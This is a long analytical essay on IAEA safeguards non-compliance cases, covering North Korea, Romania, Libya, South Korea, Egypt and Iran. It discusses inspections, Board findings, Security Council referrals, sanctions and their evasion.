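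The first gap that inspectors measured was 60 grams, below the IAEA's threshold for a discrepancy. Olli Heinonen, then an inspector on the case, told Findlay that he wanted Blix to hear of it anyway because he strongly suspected there was more undeclared material, and because North Korea had been less than forthcoming even before it concluded its safeguards agreement. He was right to press the point. The threshold reasonably screens out measurement errors in honest accounts, but dates and isotopes that contradict a declaration cast doubt on all of it, however small the amount of material.

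### The hidden storey and the refused inspection

Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The inspectors therefore looked for the waste. In September 1992 North Korea let two officials look around a building about 150 metres from the Radiochemical Laboratory. They saw a single storey containing some military equipment.

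American satellite photographs taken over several years showed that the building originally had two visible storeys. Workers had dug trenches towards the laboratory, apparently for pipes, and later piled earth around the lower storey until it was hidden. At a second site, workers had covered what looked like a nuclear waste store with soil, erased the road to it and planted trees and shrubs. Blix noted that its layout closely resembled that of a waste site at Tuwaitha in Iraq, which his inspectors knew well.

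The IAEA first asked to visit the two sites informally, thinking North Korea would accept this more easily. North Korea answered that both sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear work. It also objected that the IAEA was relying on information from a third party, and said that a visit would set a precedent for inspecting military bases. North Korea had some reason to worry about espionage, since the photographs came from the US. But Blix offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, and if military bases were exempt, a state could keep inspectors out of any site by calling it one.

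On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. The safeguards agreement allows the IAEA to request one, in addition to routine inspections, when its information is inadequate. The IAEA had never tried to use this power at an undeclared site. North Korea refused, and on 22 February Blix took the matter to a closed session of the Board.

Safeguards staff showed the governors the satellite photographs. Findlay writes that this was the first time the Board had seen American intelligence. North Korea's ambassador called the pictures fake. Brazil, China, India and Russia had opposed directing North Korea to accept the inspection, but on 25 February the Board adopted a resolution without a vote. The resolution called access to the sites "essential and urgent", the wording of paragraph 18 of the standard agreement.

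North Korea refused to receive the inspectors, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise. On 12 March it announced that it was leaving the NPT. Blix replied that the treaty requires three months' notice and that the safeguards agreement remained in force in the meantime.

On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against and four states abstaining. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) sets out the legal basis. The finding rested on North Korea's refusal to cooperate with inspectors and give them access. On the plutonium, the Board found only that the IAEA was "not able to verify" that there had been no diversion. As late as November, Blix told the UN General Assembly that his agency "has not asserted" that North Korea was diverting material for weapons, according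 to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

North Korea kept the amount of plutonium uncertain by refusing the inspection, but the refusal was itself a breach that the Board could easily prove. Governments could agree that North Korea had broken its agreement and still disagree about how dangerous the breach was.

### A mild response and a bargain with the US

The Council first responded on 8 April with a presidential statement that expressed concern and encouraged the IAEA to continue its efforts. After another month of consultations, it adopted Resolution 825 on 11 May. China objected to demanding that North Korea return to compliance, so the Council only "called upon" it to do so. In June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT, days before it was due to take effect, and began negotiations with the US.

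The reactor still held evidence. North Korea said that nearly all the fuel in it had been there since 1986. Measuring a few hundred rods from known positions could have tested this, because replacement rods would have been less irradiated. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the core without the safeguards measures the IAEA had asked for. It had said the work would take two months, but it used a new machine around the clock. It offered to let inspectors sample the rods once they were in the storage pond, but the inspectors refused because they would no longer know where in the core each rod had been. On 2 June Blix told the Council that the IAEA's ability to establish past diversion had been "seriously eroded".

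The US now sought sanctions but could not overcome Chinese and Japanese opposition. The IAEA's Board suspended technical aid worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea left the agency. Former US president Jimmy Carter feared that sanctions would make war more likely, and flew to Pyongyang to meet North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung. North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear program, and the US suspended its push for sanctions.

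The two governments turned the freeze into the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea would shut down its reactor and the Radiochemical Laboratory, stop building two larger reactors and eventually dismantle them all. In return, it would receive fuel oil and two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material, and the US would take steps towards normal relations. The IAEA would monitor the closed sites and some 8,000 used fuel rods, which by Albright's estimate held about 25 kilograms of plutonium. The suppliers would withhold key parts of the new reactors until the IAEA could certify that North Korea was fully complying with its safeguards agreement.

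In effect, the US put off the question of past plutonium production to prevent further production. Mohamed ElBaradei, who succeeded Blix, disliked the arrangement because it left North Korea in automatic non-compliance while his inspectors could do little about it. His complaint was fair, but the freeze was very valuable. One of the unfinished reactors, due for completion in 1995, could have produced 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to an IAEA account published by the UN. At that rate, it would have made roughly 300 kilograms by 2002.

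### Leaving the treaty

In October 2002 the US announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which offered a second route to a bomb. The US and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments. In December North Korea told the inspectors to leave, and in January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It claimed that it owed only one more day's notice because the rest had already run in 1993.

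Article X of the NPT allows a party to withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state remains a party, so a government under investigation can end the inspectors' legal rights by leaving the treaty. The Board did not accept that North Korea had done this. On 12 February 2003 it declared the safeguards agreement still binding, found North Korea "further in non-compliance" and reported it to the Council again, but the Council could not agree on what to do.

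A state that withdraws from the NPT remains subject to the Council's Chapter VII powers, because those come from the UN Charter. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Pierre Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, proposed that the Council declare in advance that any withdrawal after a finding of non-compliance is a threat to international peace. The state would then have to surrender all the material and equipment it had received under its safeguards agreement.

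The proposal would spare the Council from having to debate during a crisis whether a withdrawal is a threat. It would also stop a state from using the treaty to acquire technology and then leaving with it, although somebody would still have to make the state hand over the equipment. The proposal would have done less in North Korea's case, because the country had built the Yongbyon reactor itself.

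### Sanctions and how North Korea evades them

The Council acted only after North Korea had tested its weapons. In July 2006, after a series of missile launches, the Council told states to stop trade that could help the missile programme. On 9 October North Korea announced its first nuclear test, and five days later the Council adopted Resolution 1718. The resolution imposed an arms embargo and other targeted sanctions, and demanded that North Korea return to the NPT and accept safeguards.

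Inspectors returned in July 2007 under another freeze, negotiated by six governments. The following year North Korea declared that it had separated about 31 kilograms of plutonium, according to Global Security Newswire. That was about three hundred times what it had declared in 1992, but it doesn't prove that the first declaration left out kilograms of plutonium, because North Korea had separated more after the inspectors left in 2002. It had used the rods they had been guarding and had run the reactor again. In April 2009 it expelled the inspectors for good.

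Later resolutions extended the sanctions from weapons to most of the economy. By the end of 2017 the Council had banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped its oil imports. It had also barred other countries from letting North Koreans earn money on their territory, and given those countries until 2019 to send home the workers already there.

Many countries ignored the deadline. North Korea had between 35,600 and 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries, and they earned it $450 million to $800 million in 2025, according to *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 governments. The MSMT found that most of the workers were in China, and that Russia had created a student visa scheme to disguise those it took in. The North Korean government keeps 80 to 90 per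 cent of the workers' wages.

Stolen cryptocurrency brings in more. The US put the total for 2025 at over $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The ban on coal exports has also weakened. A human rights group in Seoul traced the renewed trade to a shipping network running through China and Russia, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026).

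### The end of the panel of experts

From 2009, a panel of experts working for the Council's sanctions committee investigated this kind of evasion and reported on it twice a year. In early 2019 the panel described financial sanctions as "some of the most poorly implemented and actively evaded", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Experts*.

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, and the panel closed at the end of April. Russia argued that the panel was no longer doing its job, that the sanctions heavily burdened ordinary North Koreans without achieving their aims, and that the Council should review them every year. This account comes from *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026), a briefing by the research group Security Council Report. France, the UK, the US, Japan and South Korea linked the veto to Russia's alleged purchases of North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine. A statement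 quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* accused Russia of trying to stop the panel from reporting on "Moscow's own violations".

Russia's humanitarian argument deserves consideration, but closing the panel did not ease the sanctions, and it made Russia's own conduct harder to expose. Researchers at the Open Source Centre, a British non-profit, have since traced between 8 and 11 million rounds of ammunition carried from North Korea to Russia on sanctioned ships since mid-2023.

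Russia could end the panel with a single veto because the panel's mandate expired every year unless the Council renewed it. Russia could not end the sanctions this way because they have no end date. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the US, the UK or France could veto.

In October 2024 eleven governments set up the MSMT to take over the panel's work. They are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the UK and the US. The team has published reports on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, its cybercrime and its overseas workers. Before publishing the third report in September 2026, the team notified 35 countries so that they could respond.

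The team doesn't have to negotiate its findings with Russia or China, but it lacks a UN mandate and relies on its members' own information and open sources. The UN panel included Russian and Chinese experts, which made its findings harder to dismiss as Western. Some Council members seem to feel that the new team carries less authority, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Hou (2026) reports in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* that North Korea calls the team a "ghost group" backed by the US.

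The sanctions committee still exists, and it amended an entry on its sanctions list in November 2026. In August it had no chair because Council members could not agree on who should run their committees that year. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and published sources. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, said in April 2026 that North Korea had "a few dozen" warheads and had probably built a new enrichment plant. The exterior of an extension to the enrichment plant at Yongbyon was complete by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

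### Too late, or never enough

Goldschmidt argued in 2009 that the North Korean and Iranian cases showed that governments must deal with non-compliance promptly. In the thirteen years between the Board's first report and Resolution 1718, North Korea removed the reactor's fuel before inspectors could learn its operating history, expelled the inspectors and tested a nuclear device. Sanctions might have worked better if the Council had imposed them before North Korea had a weapon to give up.

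Alternatively, the government may have valued the weapons more than anything the Council could take away. North Korea says much the same. It declared itself a nuclear-armed state in its constitution in 2012, and in October 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson said sanctions would "never work", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). A government under sanctions would say this whether or not the sanctions hurt, so its behaviour is better evidence. North Korea carried out three nuclear tests in 2016 and 2017, while the Council was cutting off most of the country's legal export earnings.

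The Agreed Framework is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this view. In 1994, while facing possible sanctions, North Korea gave up the prospect of several hundred kilograms of plutonium in exchange for oil, reactors and better relations. It was evidently willing to trade away a large part of its programme. It is much less clear that it would have traded all of it, because it put off the inspections that would have resolved questions about its past nuclear activities and later pursued enrichment in secret.

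Avoiding delay would not have been enough, because faster inspectors or a clearer report would not have changed the positions of China and Japan. The Council had the evidence in April 1993, when there was still time to use it, but China would not accept even a demand for compliance. A year later Japan, an American ally, also opposed sanctions. Carter's fear that sanctions would lead to war was a serious reason for caution.

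Delay probably explains more of the failure up to 2002, while North Korea still had something to trade and the US was willing to make a deal. After the 2006 test, the weapons themselves seem the better explanation, since North Korea would have had to give up a working deterrent in return for promises that a later US government might not keep. But the sanctions were never fully enforced for long. China and Russia, which both border North Korea, voted for every round of sanctions up to 2017, yet by 2026 they were employing most of its overseas workers.

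## Romania, Libya, South Korea and Egypt: breaches settled without sanctions

In four cases between 1992 and 2005, a state that had concealed nuclear work cooperated once the work became known, and the Security Council imposed no sanctions over it. The IAEA Board found Romania and Libya in non-compliance but reported both to the Council "for information purposes", a phrase that does not appear in the agency's Statute. It did not find South Korea or Egypt in non-compliance, and critics have called this a double standard.

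### Romania asks for an inspection

Romania's government reported the breach itself. A revolution in December 1989 had overthrown the Communist ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu. In April 1992, during a reorganisation of the nuclear research institute at Pitești, staff came across two vessels of solution and a little plutonium that nobody had declared. The new government asked the IAEA for a special inspection on 29 April.

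Inspectors confirmed that scientists in Romania had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in December 1985, according to a letter from Hans Blix in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992). That is about one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity. Findlay writes that Romania had asked the IAEA to exempt a small amount of used fuel from safeguards and then carried out the experiments. The IAEA has since been more careful about exemptions.

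Blix told the Board in June that safeguards were not designed to catch such tiny amounts, but that states still had to obey their agreements to the letter. The Board adopted no resolution. Its chair said the Board was satisfied with Romania's corrections and wanted Blix to report the matter to the Council for information. This met the Statute's requirement to report non-compliance but implied that the Council did not need to act, and the Council took no action.

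The finding did the new government very little harm, since the blame fell on the regime it had replaced. Mohamed ElBaradei, then an adviser to Blix, later wrote that the government wanted to discredit Ceaușescu further. The IAEA gave the case so little publicity that its safeguards statements for 1992 and 1993 do not mention it.

### Libya's secret talks and the handover

Libya had a nuclear weapons programme. According to the Acronym Institute, it imported 1,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate by 1980 without declaring it, and three cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, in 2000 and 2001. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge* reports that Libya also received two advanced centrifuges in 2000 and ordered 10,000 more. By late 2003 it had many parts for them, mainly casings. It also had documents on how to design and make a nuclear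 weapon. Its supplier was a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan.

In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Libyan officials approached British intelligence and opened secret talks with the UK and the US. That October, German and Italian authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port and seized centrifuge parts bound for Libya. American and British specialists then visited more than ten Libyan sites. On 19 December the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he was giving up all his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes.

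The IAEA learned of these visits only from the American and British statements that day. ElBaradei, by then its Director General, berated American and British intelligence officers at his home in Vienna for keeping such a serious breach from him. The two governments had planned to ship the sensitive equipment to the US without involving the agency, but Libya insisted that the IAEA verify its disarmament. When ElBaradei heard that officials were about to fly in and start removing equipment, he threatened to tell the Board that British and American interference had made his job impossible.

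The US agreed in January 2004 that inspectors would measure, sample and seal everything before it left Libya. Without examining the equipment, the IAEA could not have checked whether Libya's account was complete, or traced what Khan's network had sold to others. The US then took the weapon designs and most of the enrichment equipment to its laboratory at Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

On 10 March 2004 the Board found that Libya's past failures "constituted non-compliance" and asked ElBaradei to report them to the Council "for information purposes only". Kofi Annan passed the Board's resolution on to the Council in *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General* (2004). Findlay explains that Libya, with Iraq in mind, wanted to be sure that no Council member would treat the report as grounds for an attack. Some governments also hoped that gentle treatment would encourage Iran to cooperate.

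The phrase did not bind the Council, but Findlay writes in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (2016) that the Council "took the hint". In its *Statement by the President of the Security Council* of 22 April 2004, the UN Security Council welcomed Libya's decision and encouraged other countries to help Libya disarm.

Goldschmidt lists the rewards Libya quickly received to show that a report to the Security Council need not hurt the state concerned. The US began lifting its sanctions in April 2004, let Libya reopen a diplomatic office in Washington that July and took it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. In 2007 France agreed to cooperate with Libya on civilian nuclear power, and in January 2008 Libya took a seat on the Security Council.

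Libya's case, unlike Iraq's, also came to a formal end. In September 2008 ElBaradei reported that the issues were "no longer outstanding", and the Board adopted a resolution echoing his conclusion. The inspectors described Libya's account of its centrifuge purchases only as "not inconsistent" with their findings, a phrase they reserved for cases where they lacked the information to confirm a statement but knew of nothing credible against it.

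### Why Gaddafi gave up his programme, and what his fall taught

Dick Cheney credited the invasion of Iraq with persuading Gaddafi to give up his weapons programs, and pointed out that Gaddafi announced the decision only days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. On this view, Gaddafi feared he would be next.

Others credited the offer of relief from sanctions. Libya had been under UN sanctions since 1992 over the bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland. The Council suspended them in 1999, after Libya handed over two suspects, and lifted them in September 2003, after Libya agreed to compensate the victims' families. American sanctions remained, and the US made clear that it would end them only if Libya disarmed. Martin Indyk, a former Clinton administration official, wrote in 2004 that Libya had offered to give up its chemical weapons as early as 1999. If so,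 Gaddafi had wanted a deal for years before Washington offered him one in 2003.

This account doesn't easily explain why Libya ordered its 10,000 centrifuges after the Council had suspended sanctions. Whatever Libya offered in 1999, it was still spending money on a route to a bomb. It changed its mind between 2000 and 2003, and fear after the invasion of Iraq is a plausible reason. The seizure of the *BBC China* cannot have started the talks, which were already seven months old, but it showed Libya that the US and the UK knew what it was buying.

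Libya gave inspectors prompt access to every place they asked to see. ElBaradei called it "very forthcoming" and a good example to others, according to UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog report chief hails Libyan cooperation* (2004). Pressure alone does not explain this openness, since Iraq came under much heavier pressure in the 1990s, with no believable promise of relief, and disclosed its secrets piecemeal. Most likely, pressure brought Gaddafi to negotiate, and the promised rewards made it worth his while to disclose everything about his nuclear programme.

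In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi. The Security Council authorised force in March to protect civilians, NATO aircraft bombed his army, and rebels killed him in October. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, called Gaddafi's surrender of his nuclear equipment a mistake that Iran had avoided.

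The argument has historical weaknesses. Gaddafi gave up centrifuge parts, and nobody knows whether Libya could have turned them into a bomb by 2011. NATO intervened because of his response to an uprising that nobody had foreseen in 2003. North Korea first tested a nuclear device in 2006, so what happened to Libya in 2011 cannot explain why it built one.

But a government deciding whether to disarm will ask what happened to the last leader who did. The US and the UK, which had negotiated Gaddafi's disarmament with him, helped overthrow him less than eight years later. He had received trade and diplomatic recognition in return for disarming, and neither protected him from attack. A government that wants a bomb mainly to prevent an invasion would reasonably demand more than Libya got, and it is hard to see what promise from Washington would now satisfy it.

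### South Korea's experiments

On 23 August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had enriched uranium in 2000. They used lasers tuned to remove an electron from uranium-235 atoms in a vapour, so that a charged plate could pull those atoms out. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), they started with 3.5 kilograms of uranium metal and produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The average enrichment was about 10 per cent, but some reached 77 per cent. Reactor fuel is usually enriched to below 5 per cent, and weapons uranium to around 90 per cent.

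South Korea had also made about 154 kilograms of uranium metal in the 1980s, some of which later went into the laser experiments. In 1982 scientists in Seoul had dissolved a small fuel assembly containing roughly 0.7 grams of plutonium, though South Korea estimated that less than 40 milligrams ended up in the resulting solution. An official inventory dated 31 May 1982 listed the assembly as still inside the reactor. In 1983 South Korea reported it as discarded material that had never been irradiated.

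South Korea's disclosure was less voluntary than its government's account suggests. The government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge, and that it had discovered the laser work in June 2004 while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. But inspectors had found traces of plutonium at the Seoul reactor in 1997. When they asked about the traces in 1999, South Korea did not admit to separating plutonium. It acknowledged the experiment only in March 2004, after new samples had confirmed the earlier finding. It had also refused to let inspectors visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. When it let them visit in 2004, it did not allow them to take samples.

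South Korea cooperated fully from August 2004. Inspectors confirmed that the experiments were small and found no sign that they had continued. ElBaradei's report of 11 November still listed several open questions, including missing records of the plutonium experiment. On 26 November the Board's chair said that the failure to report the experiments was "of serious concern", but that the quantities were not significant (IAEA, 2004). The Board adopted no resolution and sent no report to the Council.

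### Egypt's old laboratories

Safeguards staff in Vienna discovered Egypt's breach when they noticed that Egyptian scientists had published papers about materials and experiments missing from the country's declarations. Inspectors visited the nuclear research centre at Inshas in October 2004 and learned that Egypt had failed to declare uranium and thorium compounds, uranium metal and some fuel rods. Egypt had also irradiated and dissolved small amounts of uranium and thorium, and had not provided design information for a pilot plant. Some of the work was forty years old, and Egypt had not separated any plutonium.

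ElBaradei, himself an Egyptian, attributed the failures to sloppiness and poor oversight. He said the Egyptians tried to delay the first inspection because they were ashamed of the state of the buildings, where some rooms had been shut for a decade. Egypt's nuclear authority had told the IAEA in 2004 that it lacked the power to control all the nuclear material in the country, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2009). ElBaradei left this out of his February 2005 report to the Board, in which he called the repeated failures "a matter of concern". The Board endorsed the report without making a finding.

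In 2007 and 2008 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Inshas. When an IAEA official mentioned them in a speech, Egypt's ambassador sent ElBaradei an angry letter accusing the agency of incompetence or ill intent. ElBaradei replied that he would give the Board a detailed account of Egypt's own incompetence unless the ambassador withdrew the letter. A conciliatory letter arrived within days. Egypt thought the particles had come in on contaminated transport containers. Olli Heinonen wrote in 2010 that the question was still unresolved.

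### Did the Board apply a double standard?

In November 2002, ElBaradei promised "zero tolerance" of non-compliance in every case, according to the Arms Control Association's *Safeguards Noncompliance*. Two years later, the Board made no finding of non-compliance against South Korea. Goldschmidt, who ran the safeguards department at the time, thinks South Korea was plainly in non-compliance and attributes the Board's decision at least partly to politics. He thinks the South Korean and Egyptian cases both set "unfortunate" precedents.

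South Korean officials pressed ElBaradei to leave the enrichment out of his report, according to Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009). They also lobbied in Washington, where State Department officials did not want an ally treated like Iran. The American ambassador told the Board that the breach was not worth reporting, although the US was then arguing that Iran's breaches required an automatic report. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Deterring Safeguards Violations* (2009), James Acton noted how little the US had said in public about South Korea and called for the same response whichever country broke the rules.

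John Carlson, in *Defining Noncompliance*, defends the Board's judgement. He argues that the Board had no agreed definition of non-compliance, so it was right to ask whether each breach had any real or potential significance for making weapons. He compares the cases on five factors.

| Factor in Carlson's comparison | Romania | Libya | South Korea | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion or evidence of a weapons purpose | Yes | Yes | No | No |
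| Programme with possible weapons-related elements | Planned | Yes | No | No |
| Undeclared production of fissile material (usable in a bomb) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but none separated |
| Intention to scale up production | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Obstruction of safeguards | No | No | No | No |

The Board made findings against Romania and Libya but not against South Korea or Egypt. Signs of weapons intent can explain this difference. Cooperation cannot, because by Carlson's reckoning none of the four obstructed safeguards. Voluntary disclosure cannot explain it either, since Romania and Libya came forward, while Egypt waited for inspectors to ask. Cooperation did make a difference at the next stage, when the Board decided what to ask of the Security Council.

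Some of Carlson's entries are generous to South Korea. Goldschmidt (2013), in *Serious Deficiencies Exposed by Latest IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report*, notes that South Korea too had limited what inspectors could do. It refused two visits, but the IAEA had requested them only as a "transparency measure", and South Korea's Additional Protocol was not yet in force. Its false accounting in the 1980s is harder to excuse. Carlson attributes the failures in both South Korea and Egypt to problems such as poor training and weak regulators, and that may well be right. But David Albright, the American analyst who had studied North Korea's plutonium, concluded from the high enrichment that someone in South Korea wanted the ability to make nuclear weapons.

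Carlson's argument does not easily explain why the Board found Romania in non-compliance but not South Korea. Romania carried out one set of experiments, produced a tenth of a gram of plutonium and invited the inspectors in. South Korea worked on both plutonium and enrichment over two decades and denied it when asked. Carlson argues that Romania's work had a weapons purpose, but Blix's letter to the UN described it only as "laboratory-scale research studies". It is at least as likely that the Board found Romania in non-compliance because nobody objected, including the Romanian government.

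Carlson's factors explain why South Korea and Egypt did not deserve sanctions, but not why the Board could not have made a finding and reported it for information, as it had done with Libya only eight months before South Korea's case. That would have put the breach on record without material harm to South Korea. The best argument against doing so is that South Korea's laser work was revealed because the country had accepted the Additional Protocol. If the Board had then listed South Korea alongside North Korea, other governments about to make their first declarations might have searched their old laboratories less carefully.

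That argument is weaker for Egypt, which had no Additional Protocol and had not come forward. The IAEA later concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use in 2007, which is the highest assurance it gives. Egypt still had not ratified an Additional Protocol in 2013, and Goldschmidt found that it had sent twenty accounting reports more than forty days late in 2012. Australia suggested guidelines for such decisions during the Board's debates in 2004, but the Board had not adopted any by 2009. By then, according to Goldschmidt, Iran was trying to exploit the inconsistencies between these cases and its own.

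## Iran, 2002 to 2015: from undeclared sites to sanctions and a deal

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Governments had been sharing suspicions about Iran with the IAEA since the early 1990s, but Findlay writes that the agency could act on the new allegations because they were specific and public. ElBaradei hoped to send inspectors that October. After what he called "a long list of excuses", Iran let him visit in February 2003 and confirmed that Natanz was a uranium enrichment plant and that Arak would make heavy water, which is used in a type of reactor well suited to producing plutonium.

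Building Natanz in secret did not clearly break the rules. Iran argued that it had to declare a plant only 180 days before nuclear material entered it. Other states with similar arrangements had accepted an amendment that required notice as soon as they planned a plant, but Iran had not. The case therefore depended on what Iran had done with nuclear material without telling the IAEA. In early 2003 Iran admitted importing uranium in 1991 without reporting it and using some of it in chemical experiments, but denied putting any into a centrifuge. It claimed that its centrifuge work had started in 1997 and had relied on published papers and computer simulations.

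### How swipe samples undid Iran's account

Centrifuges and their pipework leave uranium particles as small as a thousandth of a millimetre across on nearby surfaces. Inspectors wipe the surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the share of uranium-235 in single particles. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. A much higher share means that enriched uranium, or equipment that had touched it, has been in the room, but it does not show who enriched the uranium.

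In the spring of 2003 inspectors took samples at the Natanz pilot plant before Iran had fed any uranium into it. They found particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran had never declared. Iran blamed the particles on contaminated centrifuge parts bought abroad, which contradicted its claim to have developed the technology alone. In August it admitted that the programme dated from 1985 and that it had received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987.

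The IAEA's centrifuge experts had other reasons for doubt. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (August 2003), they recognised the machines at Natanz as an early European design and judged that nobody could have got so far without testing centrifuges with uranium gas. In addition, 1.9 kilograms of the gas was missing from two small cylinders that Iran had imported in 1991. Iran suggested that the valves had leaked in a store where summer temperatures reached 55°C.

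The missing gas had gone to a workshop in Tehran belonging to the Kalaye Electric Company. In March 2003 officials refused to open one of its buildings, saying they had no keys. By August, when they let inspectors take samples, Iran had substantially altered the premises. The samples still contained enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declarations. On 21 October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with imported gas, and officials soon confirmed that this was the missing 1.9 kilograms. They said the tests had enriched uranium to 1.2 per cent. Earlier in October they had told inspectors that the workshop's centrifuges had been scrapped, but at the end of the month they produced them from another site.

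Inspectors' findings also contradicted Iran's accounts of its chemical work. Iran denied ever making uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used in producing the gas for centrifuges, until inspectors found traces of it in waste. Iran had made it partly from uranium it had recorded as lost in processing. The IAEA's November 2003 report under the same title also described a twelve-year laser enrichment programme and the separation of a small amount of plutonium. It concluded that Iran had concealed many aspects of its nuclear work and breached its safeguards agreement.

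Later sampling partly supported Iran's account. By September 2005, the IAEA's analysis tended, on balance, to confirm that most of the highly enriched particles had come from abroad, Anna Langenbach of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reported that year. The particles had shown that Iran had given a false history of its programme, but they did not prove that it had made weapons-grade uranium.

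The procurement records were harder to explain. In late 2005 Iran gave the IAEA more than sixty documents about a 1987 offer of centrifuge equipment from A.Q. Khan's network. It also disclosed fifteen pages on casting and machining enriched uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape used in nuclear weapons.

### Two years without a finding

Iran had made its admissions to the IAEA by November 2003, but the agency's Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. The US had wanted a finding in June 2003. John Bolton, the American official responsible for arms control, wanted the case in the Security Council quickly. He later wrote that he had not been confident in the Council, but "at least we could check the IAEA/UN box" before doing whatever else might be necessary. Governments that had just watched the invasion of Iraq had reason to worry that this could include military action.

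France, Germany and the UK tried to negotiate instead. On 21 October 2003 their foreign ministers agreed with Iran in Tehran that it would suspend enrichment and act as if it had an Additional Protocol in force. In return, the three countries would try to settle the matter in the Board and keep it out of the Council. Jenkins, who represented Britain on the Board at the time, defends the result in his article for the Arms Control Association. He writes that the Board made a conscious political decision not to make a finding that November, and that this satisfied almost every member.

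ElBaradei made the decision easier by reporting "breaches" rather than "non-compliance". His lawyers had advised that the terms meant the same thing and that he could use either. He said he wanted to avoid prejudging the Board's decision, and he also feared that Iran would follow North Korea out of the NPT if governments pressed it too hard. Australia complained that he was letting politics into a technical judgement. Findlay replies that using the word "non-compliance" would have looked political too, which is true, since governments were by then arguing mostly about that word. But if the terms were legally equivalent, avoiding one of them mainly gave diplomacy more time.

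ElBaradei also reported "no evidence" so far linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme. Findlay considers this statement technically true but unnecessary, and it infuriated Washington. In the next sentence, which attracted less notice, ElBaradei warned that the IAEA would need some time before it could conclude that the programme was peaceful.

The Board's preference for consensus caused further delay, because any resolution had to satisfy governments that opposed a finding. In March 2004 the US, Canada, Australia and Japan wanted to condemn Iran strongly, while the three European governments wanted milder language. Washington and Tehran each privately asked ElBaradei to help with the drafting, and he recalled that the final text pleased both.

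In June 2004 Iran announced that it would resume making centrifuges despite the suspension. In November it signed the Paris Agreement with the Europeans, which defined the suspended activities more carefully, and the Board again put off a finding. In August 2005, as Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president, Iran removed the Europeans' main reason for waiting by restarting the plant at Esfahan that converted uranium ore concentrate into gas for centrifuges.

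The delay weakened the principle that a breach should lead to a prompt finding, but it was a reasonable trade while the suspension lasted. Iran ran no uranium through its centrifuges for more than two years, and for most of that time inspectors had the wider access provided by the Additional Protocol.

### The finding and the referral

On 24 September 2005 the Board abandoned consensus and voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. Venezuela voted against, while China and Russia abstained. India voted in favour, upsetting Iran, which had counted on its support.

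The first European draft would also have reported Iran to the Council. China and Russia argued that the IAEA could settle the case itself, and other governors wanted more time for diplomacy, so the Europeans removed that part. Separating the finding from the report gained votes for the finding and let the Board threaten to report Iran later if it did not cooperate. The Board waited again in November, when Russia offered to enrich uranium for Iran at a jointly owned plant in Russia. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) describes both delays as chances for Iran to choose diplomacy.

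In January 2006 Iran removed the IAEA's seals at Natanz and two other sites to resume work on centrifuges. On 30 January the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany agreed that the IAEA's Board should report the case to the Council at once, but that the Council should not act until after the Board's March meeting. This compromise won China's and Russia's votes.

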